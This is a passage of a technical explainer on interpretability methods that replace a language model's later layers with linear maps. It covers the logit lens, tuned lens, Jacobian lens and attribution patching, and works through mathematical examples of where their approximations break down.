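# Linear approximations of later layers in language model interpretability, and where they mislead

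## What it means to replace later layers with a linear map

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing vectors through a stack of layers. Interpretability researchers study these vectors, called activations. Each activation consists of hundreds or thousands of unlabeled numbers, whose significance depends on what the remaining layers do with them. Because those layers together form a complicated nonlinear function, many interpretability tools use a linear surrogate, a single linear or affine map that replaces all or part of the computation after a chosen layer. With this map, a researcher can print an activation as a list of words, or estimate how much a single neuron contributed to an answer, with little computation. How far to trust the list or the estimate depends on how closely the map matches the behavior of the later layers.

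### A transformer's forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, which presents a teaching interface for non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector, and from then on it keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ makes two additions to the stream $h$:

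$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The first addition, attention, moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results, and passes them through a softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their sum, so that they become positive weights adding up to one. The head's output at position $i$ is then

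$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight on position $j$, $x_j$ is the stream there, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training.

The second addition comes from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The activation function $\sigma$ is nonlinear and acts on each coordinate separately. The simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero. The outputs of $\sigma$ are the model's neurons. Among newer models, Llama 3 uses a gated MLP, which multiplies two different projections of the same input, and DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small MLPs.

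Modern models also normalise the stream before each attention or MLP block. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned weight and bias to each coordinate. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, so it makes a prediction after each token of the prompt.

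### Which steps are linear

A map $f$ is linear if $f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y)$ for all vectors $x$, $y$ and numbers $a$, $b$. Every linear map between these vector spaces is multiplication by a matrix $M$. An affine map also adds a constant vector $b$, so $f(x) = Mx + b$. Compositions and sums of affine maps are also affine, so if every step after layer $\ell$ were affine, one matrix and one constant vector would reproduce the rest of the model exactly.

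Many of a transformer's operations are linear, including the residual additions, the multiplications by weight matrices, and the unembedding. Attention is also linear if its weights are held fixed. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposes running a model twice, recording all the attention weights in the first run and using them as constants in the second. In a model that has only attention layers, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. Interpretability researchers call this freezing the attention. Under frozen attention, a change in an activation cannot alter which positions a head attends to, although it can in the real model because queries and keys both depend on the residual stream.

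Layer normalisation is nearly affine. Subtracting the mean is linear, and applying the learned weights and biases is affine, so the only nonlinear step is the division by a scale that varies from vector to vector. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that layer normalisation is affine if that scale is treated as a constant. When the scale is allowed to vary, doubling a vector leaves the normalised vector practically unchanged, whereas a linear map would double its output.

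MLPs are harder to replace with a linear map than attention is, and Elhage and colleagues concede that the activation function prevents them from treating MLPs the same way. With ReLU, one could fix the set of neurons that are on for a given input, and the resulting affine map would be exact until some neuron switched on or off. Smooth activation functions have no region where such a map is exact, because their slope changes continuously. Gated MLPs also multiply one function of the input by another, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model can change its choice of expert abruptly.

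| Step | Linear or affine in the stream? | What a researcher can hold constant to make it so |
|---|---|---|
| Residual addition, weight matrices, unembedding | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Attention | No: softmax, and weights multiplied by values | The attention weights |
| Normalisation | No: division by a varying scale | The scale |
| Classic MLP | No: activation function | Each neuron's slope |
| Gated MLP | No: activation function and a product of two projections | The gate's value |
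| Mixture of experts | No: the choice of expert, and the MLPs themselves | The router's output, plus the MLP terms above |
| Final softmax | No | Usually left out, by working with logits |

### Slopes, Jacobians and the first-order approximation

The first-order Taylor approximation replaces a nonlinear function near a point with an affine map. For a function of one variable, this map is the tangent line at $x$: $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + f'(x)\,\delta$. The error shrinks faster than $\delta$ as $\delta$ goes to zero, and for small $\delta$ it is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(x)\,\delta^2$.

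When an attention head divides its attention between two positions, its weight on the first is $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two scores. At $z = 0$, the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25. For a step to $z = 1$, the tangent predicts 0.75 and the true value is 0.73, which is close enough for most purposes. For a step to $z = 4$, it predicts 1.5, though an attention weight cannot exceed 1, and the true value is 0.98. The error is harder to notice when the step starts at $z = 6$, where the weight is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, or saturated. For a step back to $z = 0$, the tangent predicts a drop of about 0.015, which gives a possible weight of about 0.98, but the real drop is almost 0.5. The slope is correct in all three cases, but the last two predictions fail because the steps are too large.

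With vectors, a matrix takes the place of the slope. Let $F$ be the function that the later layers compute from an activation $h$, everything else in the prompt being held as it is. The Jacobian $J$ of $F$ is the matrix whose entry in row $p$ and column $q$ gives the rate at which output coordinate $p$ changes when input coordinate $q$ changes slightly. The approximation reads

$$F(h + \delta) \approx F(h) + J\delta.$$

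By the chain rule, $J$ is built from the Jacobians of the individual layers. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a correction, and part of any activation reaches the end unchanged. An activation can also affect the final stream at every later position, and each pair of starting and later positions has its own Jacobian.

A Jacobian is specific to the point where it is computed. A different prompt changes the attention weights and the active neurons, and therefore the matrix. The Jacobian also describes the effect of small changes in $h$, so multiplying it by the whole of $h$ requires a further assumption. The product $Jh$ equals $F(h) - F(0)$ if the Jacobian is constant along the line from the zero vector to $h$, which nothing in a transformer guarantees. Some surrogates use a Jacobian from a single prompt, and some use an average over many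 prompts. Others are trained, or simply leave out the later layers.

### Activation patching, the exact test

To test directly whether an activation matters, researchers change it and run the rest of the model. In activation patching, they overwrite some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observe the effect on the output (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). The method is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

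Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The correct next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" is "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the correct next word is "John". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs the second prompt up to some layer, replaces the residual stream at one position with the saved vector, and lets the remaining layers run normally. The researcher then measures the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If this difference shifts towards "Mary", the saved vector carried the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which positions hold that information at each layer.

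Patching also works in reverse, from the altered prompt into the original. This tests whether the original activation is necessary for the answer, whereas patching that activation into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. If either of two heads could supply the answer alone, patching into the altered run will flag both, and patching into the original run will flag neither. As Nanda notes, GPT-2 Small contains backup heads that change their behaviour when another head fails, so a head that normally supplies the answer can show little effect when patched. The test is exact because it runs the true later layers, but the meaning of the result still depends on the choice of prompts, direction and measure.

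Its drawback is the amount of computation it takes, since each replacement requires a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion nodes if every neuron at every position is counted separately. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion forward passes for one pair of prompts, and a reliable average needs many pairs.

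### Scoring components and reading activations

The first use of a linear surrogate is to avoid running a separate forward pass for each patch. Let $m$ be the measure of interest, such as the logit difference, and let $\delta$ be the difference between the saved activation and the one it would replace. Attribution patching uses the Taylor approximation to estimate the effect of the patch as the dot product of $\delta$ with the gradient of $m$ (the Jacobian of a function with a single output). One backward pass yields the gradients for all nodes, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every node. For attention heads alone, in the larger GPT-2 XL with a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000. The scores are also additive because the approximation is linear, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads'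 scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores over positions.

Nanda recommends using these scores for exploration, then running exact patching on the highest-ranked components. With this procedure, wrongly ranking a component near zero is a much more serious mistake than wrongly ranking one high, because the low-ranked component is never patched. If a component is wrongly ranked high, patching will reveal the error, so the mistake only wastes a run.

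The other use is reading what an activation contains. A lens applies a linear surrogate to the activation and then the unembedding, which produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes its Jacobian lens as equivalent to replacing all subsequent layers with one matrix, followed by the model's usual unembedding. Here the linear map is useful more for its legibility than for its speed. Apart from any normalisation the lens may apply before unembedding, each token corresponds to one fixed direction in the residual stream, and its score is the dot product of the activation with that direction. The full stack of later layers provides no such fixed directions. Researchers can compare the lens's directions across prompts, and add them to an activation or remove them from it.

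Anyone with enough computing time can check an estimated score by running the patch it approximates. Testing a lens requires some other standard of correctness, because no rerun of the model produces the true list of words for a middle layer.

### Three senses of "faithful"

Researchers use different criteria for calling a surrogate faithful. One criterion is output agreement, which means that the surrogate gives the same prediction as the full model. Researchers can measure it by counting how often the two rank the same token first, or by calculating the divergence between their probability distributions.

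Effect agreement means that the surrogate predicts what an intervention does to the full model. Barez and colleagues propose measuring it by the correlation between a method's importance scores and the effects of actual interventions, and also by the average gap between the two when the scores are meant to estimate those effects. Both measures are needed because scores that were always half the true effect would still correlate perfectly with it. A surrogate can have output agreement without effect agreement, just as two curves can cross at a point where their slopes differ. For example, a surrogate that ignored the activation and always returned the model's prediction for one particular prompt would match the output on that prompt perfectly but predict that no patch has any effect.

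A third standard is whether the lens recovers known intermediate concepts. The prompt "The currency of the country where the Colosseum stands is the" has the answer "euro", and a natural route to it passes through Italy, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. By this standard, a good lens ranks "Italy" high somewhere in the middle layers. Under output agreement, the same lens would score lower at those layers, and a lens that showed "euro" from the earliest layers onwards would score best. However, testing for intermediate concepts presumes that the model takes the route the researcher has in mind. If the model had memorised a direct link from the Colosseum to the euro, there would be no "Italy" to find, and a lens that didn't show it would be correct. Even when "Italy" does appear, an intervention is needed to test whether the later layers use it.

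## How the main linear surrogates are built

A lens replaces the later layers with a map, and the choice of map partly determines whether the lens shows "Italy" in the middle layers of the currency prompt. The simplest map leaves the activation unchanged.

### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Let $F_k$ stand for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The final stream is then $h_\ell$ plus all the later additions, and the model's logits are

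$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} F_k(h_{k-1})\Big).$$

The logit lens sets the whole sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation to an intermediate hidden state, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers contributed nothing. The method needs no training or data.

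*J-Space* (2026), a tutorial published on Hugging Face, applies the lens to Google's 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower layers, the lens produces filler words such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The lens can work because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it. It tends to fail in earlier layers because, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains, the stream has no built-in basis. A layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding. The direction for "spider" at layer 10 may therefore match an unrelated token in $W_U$, and the lens then prints that token even though the activation contains the concept.

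### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues made two changes to the logit lens. The first deals with the zero. If the later layers' additions are far from zero on average, the unembedding may depend on that average as a fixed offset, and removing it gives the unembedding an input unlike any it normally receives. They therefore replaced the missing sum with a learned constant vector $b_\ell$. The second change deals with the coordinates. The covariance of the activations drifts from layer to layer, and a few coordinates with very high variance are spread unevenly across the layers. A learned matrix $A_\ell$ converts layer $\ell$'s coordinates into those of the final layer:

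$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. If $p$ is the model's final distribution over the next token and $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution, the objective is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)}.$$

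This Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions match and large when the lens gives low probability to tokens that have high probability under the model. The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction rather than the next word in the text, so training doesn't reward it for learning things about language that the model hasn't learned.

Each $A_\ell$ starts as the identity matrix, so training begins from the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens, about 66 million tokens in total. Keeping the model's own unembedding makes this practical. With 4,000 coordinates in the stream and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, $A_\ell$ has 16 million entries, whereas training a separate unembedding would require a billion per layer. A lens trained on one model can also be used on related models. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and used it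 on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On general text, the LLaMA lens's divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

The objective rewards only agreement with the model's output. If the activation at layer 10 contains enough information for an affine map to predict "euro", training will push the lens to output "euro" there instead of "Italy", even if the model itself doesn't compute the answer until layer 30.

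### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, proposed a matrix built from derivatives. The definition in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The expectation is over prompts, starting positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ that the activation can influence. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$, then normalises and unembeds the product, which gives $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens.

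The method averages over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use that prompt makes of it. In the currency prompt, slightly strengthening "Italy" in the middle layers should make "euro" more likely, because the question is about money. In a prompt about languages, the same change should favour "Italian". Over a thousand unrelated prompts, these prompt-specific effects point in different directions and largely cancel. The average keeps what the activation does in most contexts, which for an "Italy" direction plausibly includes making the word "Italy" itself more likely at some point.

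The average includes later positions because models often retrieve information before they need it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a commentary that Anthropic invited, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model looks up facts such as basketball and Chicago, although neither word is likely to come next. The "basketball" component has its main effect several tokens later, at "of", so a derivative confined to the starting position would miss that effect.

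The matrix takes four steps to compute:

1. Run the model on a sequence of 128 tokens and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final stream, add up its values over all positions, and run a backward pass from that sum. This gives the derivative of the sum with respect to every coordinate of every stored activation.
3. Average the derivatives over the starting positions. The result is one row of the sequence's matrix, and the same backward pass supplies that row for every layer.
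4. Repeat for each remaining coordinate, then average the matrices of 1,000 sequences drawn from text similar to the model's pretraining data.

Step 2 sums over target positions, whereas the definition averages over them. Targets earlier than $t$ add nothing to the sum, because a position cannot influence the ones before it and, as *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) notes, their derivatives are zero. If every allowed pair of positions is weighted equally, the sum is larger than the average by a constant factor (64.5 for sequences of 128 tokens), which the normalisation in the readout cancels. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the Anthropic study, "final" means the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. Other variants of the recipe hold attention fixed or, like the R-lens, modify the backward pass to limit the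 build-up of error.

The lens also averages Jacobians only up to the residual stream, rather than to the logits, and then normalises the resulting vector. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to AI agents, points out that averaging the derivatives of the logits would give a different result, because the derivative of the normalisation depends on the context.

Most of the computation is in the backward passes, one for each coordinate of each prompt. A model with 4,000 coordinates needs four million backward passes for 1,000 prompts. An engineer's walkthrough, *Anthropic's J-lens*, processes eight coordinates at a time by copying the prompt eight times, which reduces the number of passes but not the amount of arithmetic. Fewer than 1,000 prompts can be enough. The reference implementation suggests about 100, according to *U-Space* (2026), and in Anthropic's tests of concept recovery the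 J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10. According to the invited review, using 10 prompts is feasible even for the largest models.

Fitting the matrix takes compute up front, but each reading then takes only one extra matrix multiplication, so whether the fit is worthwhile depends on the number of readings. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) proposes an alternative that sends extra vectors through the real later layers and so needs no fitted matrix. By its count, for a model with $L$ layers and $d$ coordinates, a J-lens fitted on $P$ prompts uses less total compute than the first-order version of this alternative only after about $Pd/(L+1)$ sequences have been read at every layer. With 100 prompts, 4,000 coordinates and 39 layers, that is 10,000 sequences. The J-lens must also be refitted for each new checkpoint of the model.

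On the tutorial's spider prompt, the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layer 22 to layer 24, several layers before the logit lens shows anything related. This is only one prompt on one small model, but it illustrates how the added matrix can make relevant tokens readable at earlier layers.

### Regression and derivatives

The tuned lens and the J-lens each use one matrix per layer, which stays the same in every context. Training a tuned lens is a form of regression that finds the map that best predicts outputs from the activations they occurred with. The J-lens instead measures how the output would change if the activation changed slightly while the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

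The derivative and the regression can disagree even in a purely linear model. Suppose one coordinate of the final stream equals $2h + 3c$, where $h$ is the activation under the lens and $c$ is an activation at an earlier position. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 2. If $c$ equals $h$ plus independent noise, a regression on $h$ alone gives a slope of 5, because it attributes to $h$ what attention brings in from the earlier position. This is one reason to call the tuned lens correlational, as its critics at Anthropic do. The invited review similarly argues that a regression picks up everything the model tends to compute later when it represents a concept such as basketball, whereas an infinitesimal change to the activation is too small to trigger that later computation and so reveals only what the activation already holds.

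That argument is an intuition, and Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) identify a case where it fails. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* they let $f$ be the function from an activation to the average final stream at the current and later positions. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then under mild conditions on $f$

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\Sigma^{-1},$$

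and the right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression. The proof uses integration by parts, which moves the derivative from $f$ to the logarithm of the probability density. For a Gaussian that derivative is linear in $h$, so the expression becomes a covariance. Averaging over a Gaussian spread of activations thus puts back the large-scale behaviour that each infinitesimal nudge leaves out.

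For other distributions, the two slopes can be far apart. Take $f(h) = \tanh(h)$, which levels off near $-1$ and $1$. If $h$ is always either $-3$ or $3$, regression gives a slope of about 0.33, but the average derivative is only 0.01 because the curve is almost flat at both points. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 3, both methods give about 0.25. The theorem also assumes that the output depends on only one activation. In the $2h + 3c$ example, the output also depends on $c$, and the slopes differ even when $h$ and $c$ are both Gaussian.

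The tuned lens also differs from the J-lens in that it minimises a divergence between probabilities instead of a squared error, includes a constant vector, and targets only the next token. The review attributes most of the J-lens's measured lead over the *logit* lens to its use of future tokens. So when the J-lens outperforms the tuned lens, that result alone does not show that derivatives are better than regression, because the two lenses also have different targets.

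### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying the unembedding by the averaged Jacobian gives a matrix $W_U J_\ell$ with one row per vocabulary token. These rows are the J-lens vectors, the fixed directions that this lens assigns to tokens. A researcher can use one vector to check for a single concept without ranking the whole vocabulary, or two vectors to replace one concept with another inside an activation. The logit lens and the tuned lens also supply a vector for each token, in the rows of $W_U$ and $W_U A_\ell$. All three lenses supply a vector for a concept only if it has its own token. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may split "photoperiodism" into several tokens, and if a lens shows only "photo", a researcher can't tell which concept the activation contains.

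A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so the J-lens vectors overlap and many different combinations of them add up to the same activation. To choose among these, the Anthropic researchers require a combination to be sparse, with at most $k$ vectors, and nonnegative, so that it can add concepts but not subtract them. The J-space is the set of all such combinations. With $k = 2$, it is the union of the flat wedges between each pair of vectors. For larger $k$, the wedges become $k$-dimensional cones. Despite its name, the J-space is not a vector space, because the sum of two of its points may need up to $2k$ vectors and so fall outside it.

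*J-Space* usually keeps $k$ at 25 or below. The paper chose this limit by adding vectors one at a time until the next one improved the fit by less than a random direction would, which in the middle layers happened at a median of about 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to the activation, and the paper approximates it with a search algorithm called gradient pursuit. This component typically accounts for no more than a tenth of the variance of the activations, so by that measure most of what the residual stream holds lies outside the J-space. Only interventions can show how much the J-space component matters.

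### Attribution patching

A lens must work for any activation that a researcher gives it. Attribution patching needs a map for only one pair of prompts and one measure $m$, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Let $n$ be a component's activation, with value $n_r$ in the run that receives the patch and $n_s$ in the run that supplies it. Written out, the estimated effect of the patch is

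$$\hat{I}(n) = (n_s - n_r)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial n}\bigg|_{n = n_r}.$$

If a head's output would change by $(2, -1)$ and the gradient is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the predicted change in $m$ is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$. The gradient comes from the receiving run because the patch would alter that run. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so scoring every component for one prompt pair takes about as much as four forward passes. The scores can be added only within a layer, because a head in layer 8 receives the output of the heads in layer 7, so scores from different layers partly count the same effect.

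Attribution patching and the J-lens both use derivatives, but they apply them to different vectors. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the difference between two activations that the model actually produced. Its estimate is exact if the gradient stays constant on the line between them. The J-lens multiplies its matrix by the whole activation, which is equivalent to taking a step from the zero vector to that activation.

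The two methods also treat variation between prompts in opposite ways. The J-lens averages signed derivatives so that effects specific to one prompt cancel. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimate before averaging, to prevent such cancellation. A head that pushes strongly towards the right answer on half the prompts and away from it on the other half should rank as important, but a signed average would put it near zero.

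### One map for all contexts, or a new one each time

The four methods differ in how widely a map applies and in how researchers obtain it.

| Method | Replacement for the later layers | Scope of one map | Source of the map | Cost of obtaining it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | All layers and contexts | Assumption | None |
| Tuned lens | Matrix and constant vector | One layer, all contexts | Regression on the model's predictions | 250 training steps, about 66 million tokens |
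| J-lens | Matrix | One layer, all contexts | Derivatives averaged over prompts and positions | One backward pass per coordinate and prompt |
| Attribution patching | Gradient of one measure | One prompt pair and one measure | Derivative at a single run | Two forward passes and one backward pass |

A linear map used for all contexts gives directions that apply across prompts, but it cannot reflect what attention and the active neurons do in a particular prompt. A map made for a single input reflects this but loses the shared directions.

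Some methods fall between these extremes. Relation-specific maps use one matrix for each kind of fact. For example, a single matrix maps musicians to the instruments they play, such as "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". Other methods are closer to the single-input extreme. The detached Jacobian is the derivative taken with quantities such as the attention weights and normalisation scales held constant. Attribution graphs trace how a model's internal features affect one another on one prompt, with that prompt's attention pattern held fixed.

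## Where the approximation error comes from: mathematical analysis

A gradient estimate loses accuracy as the step grows, and a matrix averaged over a thousand prompts may not match the derivative on any one of them. We can work out most of these errors by hand in one- or two-dimensional examples.

### Curvature along the step

If a patch changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, attribution patching estimates the effect on the output measure $m$ as $\nabla m \cdot \delta$. Taylor's theorem gives the error of that estimate:

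$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) - \nabla m\cdot\delta \;=\; \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ at $a$, and $\Phi$ collects the terms of third order and above. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) bounds the size of $\Phi$ by $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian changes along the straight line from $a$ to $a+\delta$.

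A gated MLP multiplies two projections of its input. A simple example is $m(a_1,a_2) = a_1a_2$ at the point $(1,2)$, where the gradient is $(2,1)$. For the step $\delta = (0.5, 0.5)$, the linear estimate of the change is 1.5, but the true change is $1.5 \times 2.5 - 2 = 1.75$. The missing 0.25 is exactly the second-order term $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. Doubling the step quadruples the error to 1. If only one coordinate changes, there is no error, because the curvature comes entirely from the interaction between the two.

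The cubic term can also be the whole error. The attention weight $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ has no curvature at $z=0$, so the quadratic term vanishes for the step from 0 to 1. The linear estimate is still 0.019 too high, just within the bound of 0.021.

The bound requires a smooth function. Softmax and the common activation functions GELU and SiLU are smooth, and so is normalisation except at inputs with zero variance, but ReLU is not smooth at zero. Zhang and Wang estimated $L_3$ from the Hessian at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of the component–prompt pairs they tried in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It can fail because the three points may miss the place where the Hessian changes fastest.

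It is tempting to look for the curvature in the patched component itself. Suppose a neuron computes $f(z)$ and the rest of the network computes $g$ from its output. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\,g(f(z)) = g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2 + g'(f(z))\,f''(z).$$

The neuron's curvature, $f''$, appears only in the second term. A neuron on a straight stretch of its activation function can still have a badly wrong gradient score if its output changes a later attention pattern. Across three models, Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative through the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local one, and that the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). We can therefore learn very little about whether a neuron's attribution score is reliable by inspecting its activation function.

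### Saturation

Suppose a patch moves the difference $s$ between two attention scores from 6 to −2, so the head switches from attending mostly to the first position to attending mostly to the second. The weight $\sigma(s)$ on the first position falls from 0.998 to 0.119. The table compares this change with estimates from the gradient at $s=6$, and the reverse change with estimates from the gradient at $s=-2$.

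| Step | True change | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 6 to −2 | −0.878 | −0.020 | −0.098 |
| From −2 to 6 | +0.878 | +0.840 | +3.399 |

At $s = 6$ the slope of the curve is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate misses 98% of the effect. The second-order term recovers less than a tenth of what is missing, because the curvature there is also small. Adding more terms does not fix this, because the Taylor series of $\sigma$ around 6 converges only for steps shorter than about 6.8, and this step has length 8.

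The estimate from $s=-2$ is good only because the slope there, 0.105, happens to be close to the average slope over the whole interval, 0.110. Adding the second-order term raises the estimated change to 3.4, which is impossible for a weight that has to stay between 0 and 1.

Whether attribution patching finds a head can therefore depend on the direction of the patch. The method takes its gradient in the receiving run. If a head attends almost entirely to one position in that run, it can score near zero, even though swapping the two prompts would rank it near the top.

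Zhang and Wang propose a warning sign called the reliability score, which is the size of the quadratic term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. The score is 4.0 for the step from 6 and 3.0 for the step from −2, both well above about 1, where the error may rival the estimate. But the actual error is 43 times the estimate in the first case and 5% of it in the second. For steps this long, the score shows that the expansion has broken down, but not how large the error is.

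Splitting the patch into $K$ equal parts, and recomputing the gradient and second-order term for each, shrinks the bound on the remainder in proportion to $1/K^2$. For the step from 6 to −2, four parts give an estimate of −0.949 and eight give −0.894.

### Cancellation

A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which is 95% too small. If it understates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is almost twice the true value. In general, when the direct effect $D$ is estimated correctly, the relative error in the total is the relative error in the indirect effect $I$ multiplied by $|I|/|D+I|$, which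 is 19 in this example.

When the direct and indirect effects cancel, there is no reason to expect their approximation errors to cancel too. The direct path passes only through additions, the final normalisation and the unembedding, so it is nearly linear, while the indirect path passes through the attention layers and MLPs, where most of the curvature arises. Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation as a distinct cause of false negatives in attribution patching. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are one plausible source of cancellation, since they compensate when another head's contribution drops. Taking absolute values before averaging over prompt pairs does not help, because the effects have already cancelled within each pair.

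### The missing constant

The Taylor expansion of the later layers $F$ around a reference activation $h_0$ can be rearranged as

$$F(h) \approx F(h_0) + J(h-h_0) = Jh + \big[F(h_0) - Jh_0\big].$$

The Jacobian lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the bracketed constant. This doesn't alter the predicted effect of a change, because the constant is the same before and after and cancels. But it can alter which token ranks first. Suppose $Jh$ gives "Italy" a score of 2.0 and "the" a score of 0.5, while the constant adds 3.0 to "the" and nothing to "Italy". "Italy" ranks first without the constant, but "the" ranks first with it, at 3.5 to 2.0. A surrogate meant to match the model's output needs the constant, but a researcher looking for intermediate concepts may be better off without it.

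The tuned lens includes a trained constant, a vector that is the same for every activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, removing this constant made the tuned lens's readouts almost identical to those of the logit lens. The tuned lens's better match to the model's output at those depths therefore came almost entirely from the constant.

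Dropping the constant does not remove everything that readouts have in common. If activations have a nonzero average $\mu$, $J\mu$ contributes to every readout. The LessWrong post *J-Lens a Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a shared bias term that had a 0.656 correlation with log token frequency, and $J\mu$ may be part of that term.

### Normalisation

For normalisation, the dropped constant can be the whole output. Take a simplified version that rescales a vector to length 1, so that $h = (3,4)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its Jacobian at that point is

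$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.128 & -0.096\\ -0.096 & 0.072\end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = \begin{pmatrix}0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product is zero because lengthening $h$ does not change the output, so the derivative in the direction of $h$ vanishes.

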